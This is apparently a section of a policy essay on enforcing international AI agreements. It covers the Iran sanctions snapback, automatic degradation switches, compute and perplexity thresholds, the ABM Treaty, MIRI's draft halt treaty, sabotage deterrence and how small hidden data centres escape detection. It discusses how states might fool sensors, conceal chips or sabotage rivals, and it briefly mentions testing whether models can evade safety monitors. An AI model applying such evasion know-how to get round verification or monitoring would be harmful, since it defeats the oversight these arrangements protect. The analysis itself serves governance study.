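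Negotiators could specify that the old terms continue unless both sides agree to new ones. This would stop a moderately stronger state from getting its way by letting the agreement lapse, but it would not restrain a state strong enough to ignore the old terms.

### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

The lagging party's ability to rejoin the race can give the leader a reason to keep sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states looking for a breakthrough in AI. Neither knows how many smaller discoveries it will take. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery is valuable in itself, and a state benefits more from it while the other lacks it. The first state to reach the breakthrough gains in every later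 period, and the other loses.

Under the agreement, the lagging state does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the lagging state an older one, so the gap between them never changes. If either state breaks the agreement, both stop cooperating for good. The leader no longer risks being overtaken, the lagging state gets discoveries without paying for them, and both suffer fewer accidents.

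In some cases, sharing works only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the lagging state has to be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader is too confident of winning to keep sharing. Higher stakes can help. In this example, a state that loses the race loses 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduce that loss to 1, sharing fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

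Paying the lagging state to stay out of the race can fail even where sharing discoveries would succeed. A single large payment does not work, since the recipient can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can fail because the leader keeps making discoveries while the other state makes none, so the gap grows. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was six discoveries ahead, because the other state would then have no hope of catching up. When the lead reaches five, the lagging state sees that the payments are about to end and starts racing while it still can. The leader expects this and stops paying at four. The same reasoning applies at each smaller lead, so the two states never make the deal. This is most likely when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. If discoveries are slow, the payments may last long enough to be worth accepting.

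Sharing can sometimes work without full monitoring. If the lagging state cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, the leader can hand over a discovery at fixed intervals. The agreement still holds for some parameter values in the model, but a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to share and make it appear to be cheating.

Stafford and Trager compare the arrangement to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries gave up pursuing nuclear weapons and nuclear powers promised help with civilian technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added that promise after countries without nuclear weapons, several of them capable of building them, objected to the first draft. The promise's effect is disputed. Some of the research Stafford and Trager cite finds that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of those studies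 also finds that joining the treaty made this less likely.

The nuclear bargain began after the first five countries had the bomb, whereas the bargain in the model ends with the breakthrough. The leader does not share that last discovery, and neither state can act afterwards. The lagging state keeps the earlier discoveries it received, but it can no longer threaten to race, so the leader no longer has a reason to share.

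## Automatic penalties: the Iran sanctions snapback and proposals for AI

When the leading state stops sharing, the other states must decide how to respond, and while they argue, it can threaten some of them and buy off others. Negotiators can try to prevent this by agreeing in advance on a trigger, an event or measurement that starts a penalty without a new decision. The best-known real example is the snapback in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a single complaint could bring back United Nations sanctions.

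### How the snapback got around the veto

Under the deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The United States and its European allies wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. Normally, the Council can impose sanctions only with nine of its fifteen votes, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have blocked an attempt to restore the sanctions.

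Under Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in July 2015, any participant in the deal could complain to the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old sanctions came back unless that motion passed. Russia could not block their return with a veto, because it would need the motion to pass, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. The right to complain would expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

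### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it complained to the Council, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members objected. The Council's presidents declined to act on the complaint, and the Council never voted. The United States announced in September that the UN sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored this, and the next American administration withdrew the claim in early 2021.

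Britain, France and Germany had opposed the American attempt, but they made their own complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a motion to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China called this invalid, partly because they thought the Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes.

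Reversing the vote mattered because Russia and China would have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions, even if it had won the required nine votes. Under the snapback, they needed nine votes to keep the sanctions lifted and had only four.

The snapback clause failed in 2020 and worked in 2025 because most governments rejected the United States' right to use it but accepted the Europeans' right to do so. Sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto the penalty, but governments could still dispute whether anyone had validly started the countdown. Starting it was also a political choice, and although Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, the Europeans waited until seven weeks before their right to complain expired in 2025.

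### Sanctions without inspectors

The UN sanctions were still legally in force a year later. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The European Union had restored its own sanctions within two days of the snapback.

The snapback also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the panel never started work. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that Council members had to agree unanimously on the panel's members and could not. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension.

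| Step | What happened if the Council did nothing | Who could block action |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the sanctions lifted | The sanctions returned | Any permanent member |
| Appointing the experts | No panel | Any Council member |
| Extending the panel's mandate | The mandate ended | Any permanent member |

The drafters made the sanctions return by default, but left the monitoring dependent on a Council vote that any permanent member could veto. Russia told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that Iran's nuclear programme was no longer on the agenda, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, accused Russia and China of trying to hide their own prohibited dealings with Iran. The Associated Press mentions a possible substitute, a monitoring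 team outside the UN that would include the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Those four and seven other countries set up a similar team for North Korea in 2024, after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on that country.

Iran did not return to its nuclear commitments either. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). But Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites two months before the European complaint, and a longer war followed in 2026, so it is hard to tell what the sanctions would have achieved alone.

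### When the strongest state is the target

The United States, the strongest party to the nuclear deal, abandoned it in 2018, and the snapback could not punish the United States for leaving. Iran was a participant and could have complained, but the penalty was sanctions on Iran no matter who complained. Iran's only practical remedy was to stop honoring its own commitments under the deal.

Negotiators of an AI treaty could write a snapback that applied to every party. If the leading AI power broke the treaty, the others would have to cut off trade, chips or investment unless a vote stopped them. Suppose the leader would gain 10 by breaking the treaty and lose 15 under a complete embargo. The embargo deters the leader only if the states that take part can inflict more than two thirds of that loss. Russia and China refused to recognise sanctions on Iran, even though Iran could not seriously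 threaten either of them. A leading AI power could threaten its trading partners much more seriously than Iran could, and could offer its best models to those that kept trading.

A legal trigger would still help somewhat, because willing governments could act at once and the leader could not spend months blocking a resolution. But it cannot make reluctant governments enforce the penalty, so the case for an automatic penalty is stronger when nobody has to carry it out, as with chip rules that expire unless several states renew them.

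### Penalties built into the leader's own systems

Patell and Guest cite the snapback as a partial precedent for what they call automatic degradation, a mechanism that would impose a penalty on the country that operates it. If credible evidence indicated that the United States had launched a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation, some of its important assets would lock or destroy themselves. These assets could be AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that automatically cuts the power to crucial military data centres. They compare the idea to escrow, with the mechanism holding the deposit.

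This avoids a weakness of an ordinary deposit, which is that the host could be frightened or bribed. But the equipment would be on the leader's own territory, where its engineers would have years to find a way to disconnect it. The penalty also comes after the attack, and a leader that has just disarmed its main rival may need its military data centres far less. To deter it, the lock would have to cover assets that stay valuable after a victory, such as the computers that run banks and factories. Losing those assets by accident would also harm the most people.

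A lock can be temporary, but if the leader would gain 10 by attacking and lose 1 for each month of the lock, the lock has to last more than ten months to deter an attack. A false alarm would then harm the leader just as much, unless somebody could end the lock early. Patell and Guest are unsure whether to include such an override, because a dominant state might find a way to use it after a real attack, but without it a mistake could be disastrous. A lock with a total penalty of 15 deters an attack worth 10 only if the leader thinks it has less than a one-in-three chance of forcing an override.

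A compromise modeled on the snapback could keep the lock in place by default and lift it only if five of seven other governments voted to end it. The leader might lose the use of its systems for a month after an obvious false alarm, but after a real attack it would have to win over or intimidate five governments to get them back. This relies on those governments being honest, though, and some might be happy to leave an innocent rival's systems locked.

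### False alarms and faked attacks

The better an automatic penalty deters attacks, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the sensors would detect 95 per cent of real attacks and falsely report an attack in 1 per cent of peaceful years. If the chance of a real attack is 1 per cent a year, about half of all alarms are genuine. If the threatened penalty reduces that chance to 0.1 per cent, only about 9 per cent of alarms are genuine, and most penalties would fall on a state that had done nothing.

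A rival might also fake an attack to cripple the leader, and it would gain more from this if the penalty were harsher. Patell and Guest compare this with the problem of fooling an "active shield", a proposed weapon that stays locked until somebody attacks its owner. An enemy can keep a shield locked by hiding its own attack, perhaps by jamming a signal, but to trigger automatic degradation it has to produce evidence of an attack that never happened. If the evidence is a digitally signed message, forging it may be harder than jamming it. If the evidence comes from physical sensors, such as radar or seismometers, faking an attack convincingly may be easier than hiding a real one completely.

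The leader wants to attack without setting off the sensors. Requiring several kinds of sensor to agree protects the leader against faked alarms but also makes the sensors easier for it to deceive. Suppose there are three independent kinds. In a crisis, each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting an attack, and the leader has a 30 per cent chance of silencing each one before a real attack.

| Sensors that must report an attack | Chance of a false alarm in a crisis | Chance that the leader escapes the penalty |
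|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 22% |
| All three | 0.01% | 66% |

Two out of three looks best here, but the chances would be worse if one cyberattack could defeat all three kinds at once, and the leader would presumably have the best AI for finding such an attack. Negotiations over the sensors would also be awkward, because each side has a reason to push for the evidence it privately knows how to fake or hide.

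### New systems without the trigger

The leader could also train new AI systems or build new weapons that the trigger does not cover. If its existing data centres have 100 units of computing power and it adds 50 units a year outside the arrangement, after two years the penalty would remove only half of its computing power. Patell and Guest point out that building a second set of systems is expensive, which should discourage it a little. They also suggest, much more speculatively, that evidence of such systems could set off the penalty.

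That would turn a mechanism for detecting attacks into one for detecting AI development, which is much less conspicuous. Negotiators can describe an attack in a treaty fairly easily, but to prohibit a new AI system, they have to specify how capable a system may be and how anyone would find out if a system exceeded that limit.

### Treaties that apply only near a threshold

Negotiators of a conditional treaty would face the same problem. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post in 2025 called on Washington and Beijing to sign an AI safety treaty that would restrict development only when models came close to causing global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe. Controls on computing power would make developers cooperate with the institutes.

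The main attraction is that governments could sign without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. A government that expects it in three years would have a treaty in time, while one that expects it much later would give up nothing until then. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that the limits will apply within ten years, and would lose 50 units if they did. Its expected loss from signing is then only 10 units.

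But if the threshold comes near, the loss is 50, and the leader has to bear it first. Suppose the threshold is 100 on a capability scale, the leader is at 90, its rival is at 60, and each gains 10 a year. The leader has to stop after one year, and its rival draws level three years later. A lagging party would welcome this, while the leader would have a strong incentive to argue that its newest model was still safely below the threshold.

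The article does not specify what would happen if the institutes disagreed. If restrictions began only after all of them judged a model dangerous, the leader's own institute could block the restrictions indefinitely. If the default were reversed, as in the snapback, development above the threshold would stop unless, for example, two thirds of the institutes certified that it was safe. The leader would then need foreign votes to continue. It could still ignore the result, though not by claiming that the question was undecided.

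### Training compute as the measure

Compute is the most convenient thing to measure. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can estimate a run's total compute before it finishes. But developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute.

Recent figures from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, suggest that compute limits could fail to catch many advanced models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is much less than outsiders had estimated. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would limit developers outside the project to 10²⁷ operations per model, which is enough to train ten such models.

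backslashN (2026) called the figure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the largest ones. By his guess, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods that became available later in 2026 would reproduce it with about 10²⁶. If he is right, a limit of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have blocked the original model but allowed an equally capable one within the same year. Another reader concluded that secret projects must be easier, and a long pause harder to sustain, than advocates of a pause had assumed.

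### The dispute over perplexity

A measure of what a model can do would not have this weakness. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss.

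Pachocki proposed that each company promise not to pass a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improved, with the first one depending on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where that first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, so the proposal does not yet include a penalty.

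Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute, because a more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity even if the number of operations stays the same. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed OpenAI's data for purposes like this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that one of them, Ajeya Cotra, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

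Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 that the measure misses too much. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Faisal gives the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
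|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

All four are OpenAI models. The first three have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. A treaty that banned any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe.

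A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models with public weights and the same perplexity, progress is 52% as fast as the overall pace at the frontier. If frontier scores would otherwise rise by 10 points a year, a cap would leave a rise of about 5, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 7.5. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' private models, especially once a cap forces everyone to concentrate on the later stages of training. A treaty that halves the pace could be worth having, but negotiators should expect capabilities to keep rising under the cap.

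Comparing perplexity between countries would also take care, because models split text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to predict. Suppose the American model splits a passage into 250 pieces with a perplexity of 8, and the Chinese model splits it into 200 pieces with a perplexity of 12. The American model needs 3 bits per piece, or 750 in all, and the Chinese model needs about 3.6, or 717 in all. The Chinese model has the worse perplexity but predicts the passage better. Inspectors could instead compare total bits on the same new text. They would still need access to each pretrained model, and they would need to be sure it was the one the developer went on to use.

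### Who takes the measurements

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a treaty would try to control, but they tend to come later and need more cooperation from the developer.

| Measure | When inspectors could know it | Main gap |
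|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | More efficient methods |
| Perplexity | During or after pretraining | Later stages of training |
| Capability tests | After training | Abilities the developer conceals |
| Speed-up of AI research | While staff use the model | No agreed way to measure it |

A model that fails a capability test already exists, so a leading state could keep the weights and leave the treaty. A compute limit might stop the training run before the model reaches that point. It would therefore make sense to use a crude compute limit to decide which runs need inspection, and better measures to decide whether those runs may continue. Given Anthropic's figures, the compute limit would have to be low.

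Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule for itself, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If states agreed to such a wait, inspectors would only have to check when training finished and whether anyone used the model too early, without measuring its capability. Two weeks would give the lagging parties a warning but very little time to respond.

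All these measures depend on information from inside the leader's laboratories. Kaplan proposes that independent auditors work inside the companies. In a treaty, the auditors would include foreigners, and the leader could expel them, much as Russia and China blocked the experts on Iran. The parties could make up for this by treating missing reports as a breach. The restrictions would begin if the auditors did not sign a certificate each month, whether the leader had trained a forbidden model or had only denied the auditors access.

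The same approach could keep a compute limit up to date even if the leader would veto a lower one. Suppose the limit falls to a third of its level every year, to match a threefold gain in training efficiency, unless all parties agree to keep it unchanged. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and the leader would need the others' consent to keep it higher. After six years it would be about 1.4 × 10²³, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By then the treaty would apply to many universities and small companies, which inspectors would also have to check.

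## Agreements that stop any state from pulling ahead

Besides triggering penalties, a limit on AI development that applies to every state could keep any of them from building far better AI than its rivals. The treaty would then not have to bind a state that had pulled ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement on missile defences in 1972, and it lasted thirty years.

### The treaty that kept both sides vulnerable

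The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a later amendment cut the number to one. These limits left cities undefended, but missile defences are most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose A and B have 1,000 missiles each, and A also has 100 interceptors. The interceptors would make little difference against all 1,000 of B's missiles. But if A first destroyed 900 of them on the ground, it might stop most of the 100 that B could still fire. B would foresee this and build more missiles, or fire early in a crisis. According to Forethought, the treaty preserved mutual vulnerability, which made breaking the peace less attractive.

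The treaty set no penalty for a breach, but each side had reason to comply because the other could answer a new defence with more missiles. Neither side would have gained much from a surprise breach, since a nationwide defence needed large radars that took years to build and were easy to see from space.

Either side could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia's economy was by then about a thirtieth the size of the American one, so it could hardly threaten a new arms race. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not endanger Russia. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force.

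The shift in power explains why the United States could leave the treaty with few consequences better than it explains why it wanted to leave. Ronald Reagan had launched a programme to build a national missile defence in 1983, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower. The United States also kept to the treaty through the 1990s, when Russia was at its weakest. Bush's stated reason for leaving was the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states, and North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. Most likely, the Soviet collapse removed the main reason to stay, and other motives then determined when the United States left.

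Russia kept its nuclear deterrent after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The United States has since installed a few dozen interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop Russia's arsenal. A state that had given up advanced AI under a treaty might have nothing comparable to fall back on if its rival left.

### A draft treaty to halt AI development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop AI development almost everywhere, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fear that AI smarter than people at all mental tasks could cause human extinction. The treaty's limits would also prevent any party that obeyed them from gaining a decisive lead through new AI.

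| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with a few exceptions |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping computing power worth more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips together | Only at declared, monitored sites |

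States would have 120 days to move any group of chips larger than sixteen H100s to declared sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations at half their top speed and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored group of this size would therefore take too long to train a banned model, though it could reach the lower limit for retraining an existing model in about ten weeks.

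Better training methods would undo this. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then four years after signing, sixteen H100s could do in nine days what had taken them two years. The draft therefore bans research into much more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, which makes this monitoring conceivable. It would be far less useful once AI systems did most of the research. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would then also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspection.

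They suggest building the treaty in stages. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and early work on verification, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would belong among these early steps. The two states would next negotiate the limits and test the inspections. The limits would take effect only after these stages, so one state could pull ahead while the two were still building confidence.

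### Who could punish the United States or China

At first, the treaty's governing council would consist of the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. Each would run its own intelligence effort to make up for this.

The draft's one way around the veto is to let a state with credible evidence of a dangerous AI project take "protective actions" without the council's permission. The state should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is proportionate. The council reviews the attack afterwards, though an attacker with a seat on the council could presumably veto any criticism.

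Protection against a breach by the United States or China therefore depends on the other's ability to use force quickly. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at the speed assumed above. That is a hundred times the limit, and more than Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and one more day to admit inspectors if the council orders an inspection. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down all AI chips and the factories that make them, which could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but decided that this was probably not worth losing useful AI.

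The force must also be likely to succeed. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 10 to A, and A loses 5 if B stops it. If B has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, A expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 and is better off complying. If B's chance falls to 50 per cent, A expects a gain of 2.5. B needs at least a two-thirds chance to deter A. B's chance of stopping a breakout could fall even if nobody trains a forbidden model, because a treaty that halts AI development does not halt economic growth, work on missile defence or the decline of an ally.

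The withdrawal clause is stricter than the ABM Treaty's. A state must give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. But a leading state could announce its withdrawal and keep the chips, and the others would again have to decide whether to attack. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches, chip licences and data centres abroad as possible additions but leave them out of the draft.

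### Limits that still allow progress

Aarne and Petrie describe several less drastic ways to preserve the balance of power. Besides compulsory sharing, mutual vetoes and a joint project, they consider four kinds of cap, each of which leaves some room for a state to pull ahead:

| What the agreement caps | How a state could still pull ahead |
|---|---|
| Size of each training run | Better methods, found with its spare computing power |
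| Total computing power | Better methods |
| Tested capabilities of models | Hiding abilities, or running more copies |
| Size of military forces | Cyberattacks, persuasion and better strategy |

The cap on training runs is fairly easy to check, but it still lets one state pull far ahead. Suppose state A has twice as much computing power as state B and uses the surplus to run AI systems that research better training methods. If B's methods become three times as efficient each year and A's become nine times as efficient, then after two years A gets nine times as much as B from a training run of the same permitted size. A cap on total computing power would reduce this advantage, and inspectors could enforce it by tracking the chip supply, without putting special devices on the chips.

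A veto could also be narrower than the chip licences considered earlier. It might cover only new kinds of training run that advance the frontier, or much larger deployments of existing models.

States that expect to lead would rather make a smaller promise, which Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. The leader would keep its AI but promise not to build anything that could defeat other states' nuclear forces. A ban on known technologies, such as advanced missile defences, would resemble the ABM Treaty. Unforeseen technologies are much harder to cover, because inspectors might have to watch the leader's entire research system. By the time such a technology appeared, the lagging party would be far behind economically and in a poor position to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press for a balance of power early, while they still have some leverage.

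Forethought's version, which it calls iterative growth, would let both states grow as long as they grow in step. If one grows too fast, the other retaliates. This works only if each state can see the other's strength, both care enough about future cooperation, and no single breach can be decisive.

The condition about decisive breaches is very hard to meet. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year to each state, and each values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's. Cooperating for ever is then worth 10. A state that cheats gets 3 in the first year but, because of retaliation, only 0.5 in each later year. That is worth 7.5 after the same discounting, so the state does better to cooperate. Now suppose cheating might instead bring a decisive advantage that gives the state 3 every year, which is worth 30. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of gaining that advantage exceeds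 about 11 per cent.

If states grow in small steps, a rival has several chances to notice and respond before one of them pulls decisively ahead. Suppose two states start equally strong, and one needs 1.5 times the other's strength to win. If its rival stands still, a single doubling is enough, but it would take five steps of 10 per cent. Forethought still worries that states could build up the decisive technologies in secret, in which case the size of the official steps would hardly matter.

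### Threatening to sabotage the leader

States might hold each other back without signing an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes escalating measures, from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat of sabotage alone might persuade states to restrain themselves, if each can see what the other is doing and can stop it.

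A short calculation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why ordinary deterrence does not carry over to an AI race. Let V be what a state gains from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. The strike pays only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is positive, so V must exceed

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

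If π is 0.5, D is 100 and I is 1, V must exceed 102. If D doubles, V must exceed 202, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. In the paper's model of an AI race, the threshold does not depend on D, because a state that waits is no safer when its rival's AI can cause the same catastrophe. Sabotage is meant to restore a reason to wait by making a race for dominance likely to fail.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a state from pulling ahead. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to attack. A state whose data centre is sabotaged can rebuild it or train its models elsewhere. The saboteur also risks a war, since the 2018 American nuclear strategy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A lagging state might prefer the risk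 of being dominated to the risk of war.

A commenter on their article says that a state crosses a usable line when it sets thousands of AI systems to work on fully automated AI research. The commenter expects this research to take months to produce a decisive lead, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. The commenter also counts stealing the model weights as a kind of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap without destroying anything. These answers are reasonable if progress takes months, but weaker if the leader already uses AI for much of its research, because there may be no clear day on which the research becomes fully automated.

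Sabotage also depends on data centres staying easy to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that improvements in chips and algorithms will make deterrence by sabotage temporary, and a leader could bury or scatter its data centres. States that wanted to preserve the threat might agree to keep their chips in a few large, exposed sites, much as the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed. MIRI's plan to gather chips at declared sites would have this effect. But limits on defences would be harder to verify than under the ABM Treaty, because satellites could detect missile-defence radars but cannot detect better defences against cyberattack, which a leader in AI would probably develop first.

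Some analysts would take nearly the opposite approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, without disrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience makes a surprise attack less tempting, but if the leader's data centres become resilient too, the lagging party loses its means of stopping the leader.

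### How small a data centre can escape notice

Both treaties and sabotage require states to find each other's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing a limit on computing power into three tasks: keeping new chips from reaching uncontrolled sites, finding uncontrolled chips that already exist, and stopping controlled sites from breaking the rules. As AI needs less computing power, each task involves smaller groups of chips. The "enforcement breaking point" is the group size at which an enforcement method stops working.

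They find a numerical breaking point only for detection, at about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary ones. The times below again assume chips running at half speed:

| Hidden H100s | Visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
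|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 4 months |

A site with 1,000 chips could thus break MIRI's limit in 12 days, and satellites would probably miss it. This would matter little at first if only models trained with 10²⁶ operations were dangerous, because the site would need three years to train one. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same model would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, and 1,000 chips could train it in a little over four months. The smallest site that inspectors have to worry about would then have shrunk from about 10,000 chips to 1,000, too few for satellites to detect reliably.

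The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If sites are deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would stay hidden. The research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Intelligence agencies may do better by using informants, sales records and electricity data.

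New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Inspectors can follow each chip from the factory, even if small groups of chips matter, and the parties could stop production if tracking failed. Controls on new chips would weaken only if dangerous AI needed so little computing power that a state could use simpler chips made in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors would lose track of hidden data centres well before computing needs fell that far.

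They are also fairly optimistic about controlled sites, because inspectors monitor each chip and the operator can cut the power to a whole building. This is technically right, but they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would follow a violation. A government that controls the building can keep the power on while it violates the agreement. So detection may be the weakest point against a smuggler or a small state, while a leading state's easiest way out of the agreement may be to seize its own declared sites, as in the example of the 100,000 H100s.

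### The costs of a halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose large costs on industry and financial markets, and expose some secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers they could abuse, though Scher and colleagues think uncontrolled AI would concentrate power more. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow specialised AI in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. The economic loss could still be large. If new general-purpose AI would have added 1 percentage point a year to growth in an otherwise static economy, a twenty-year halt would leave output 18 per cent lower than it would have been.

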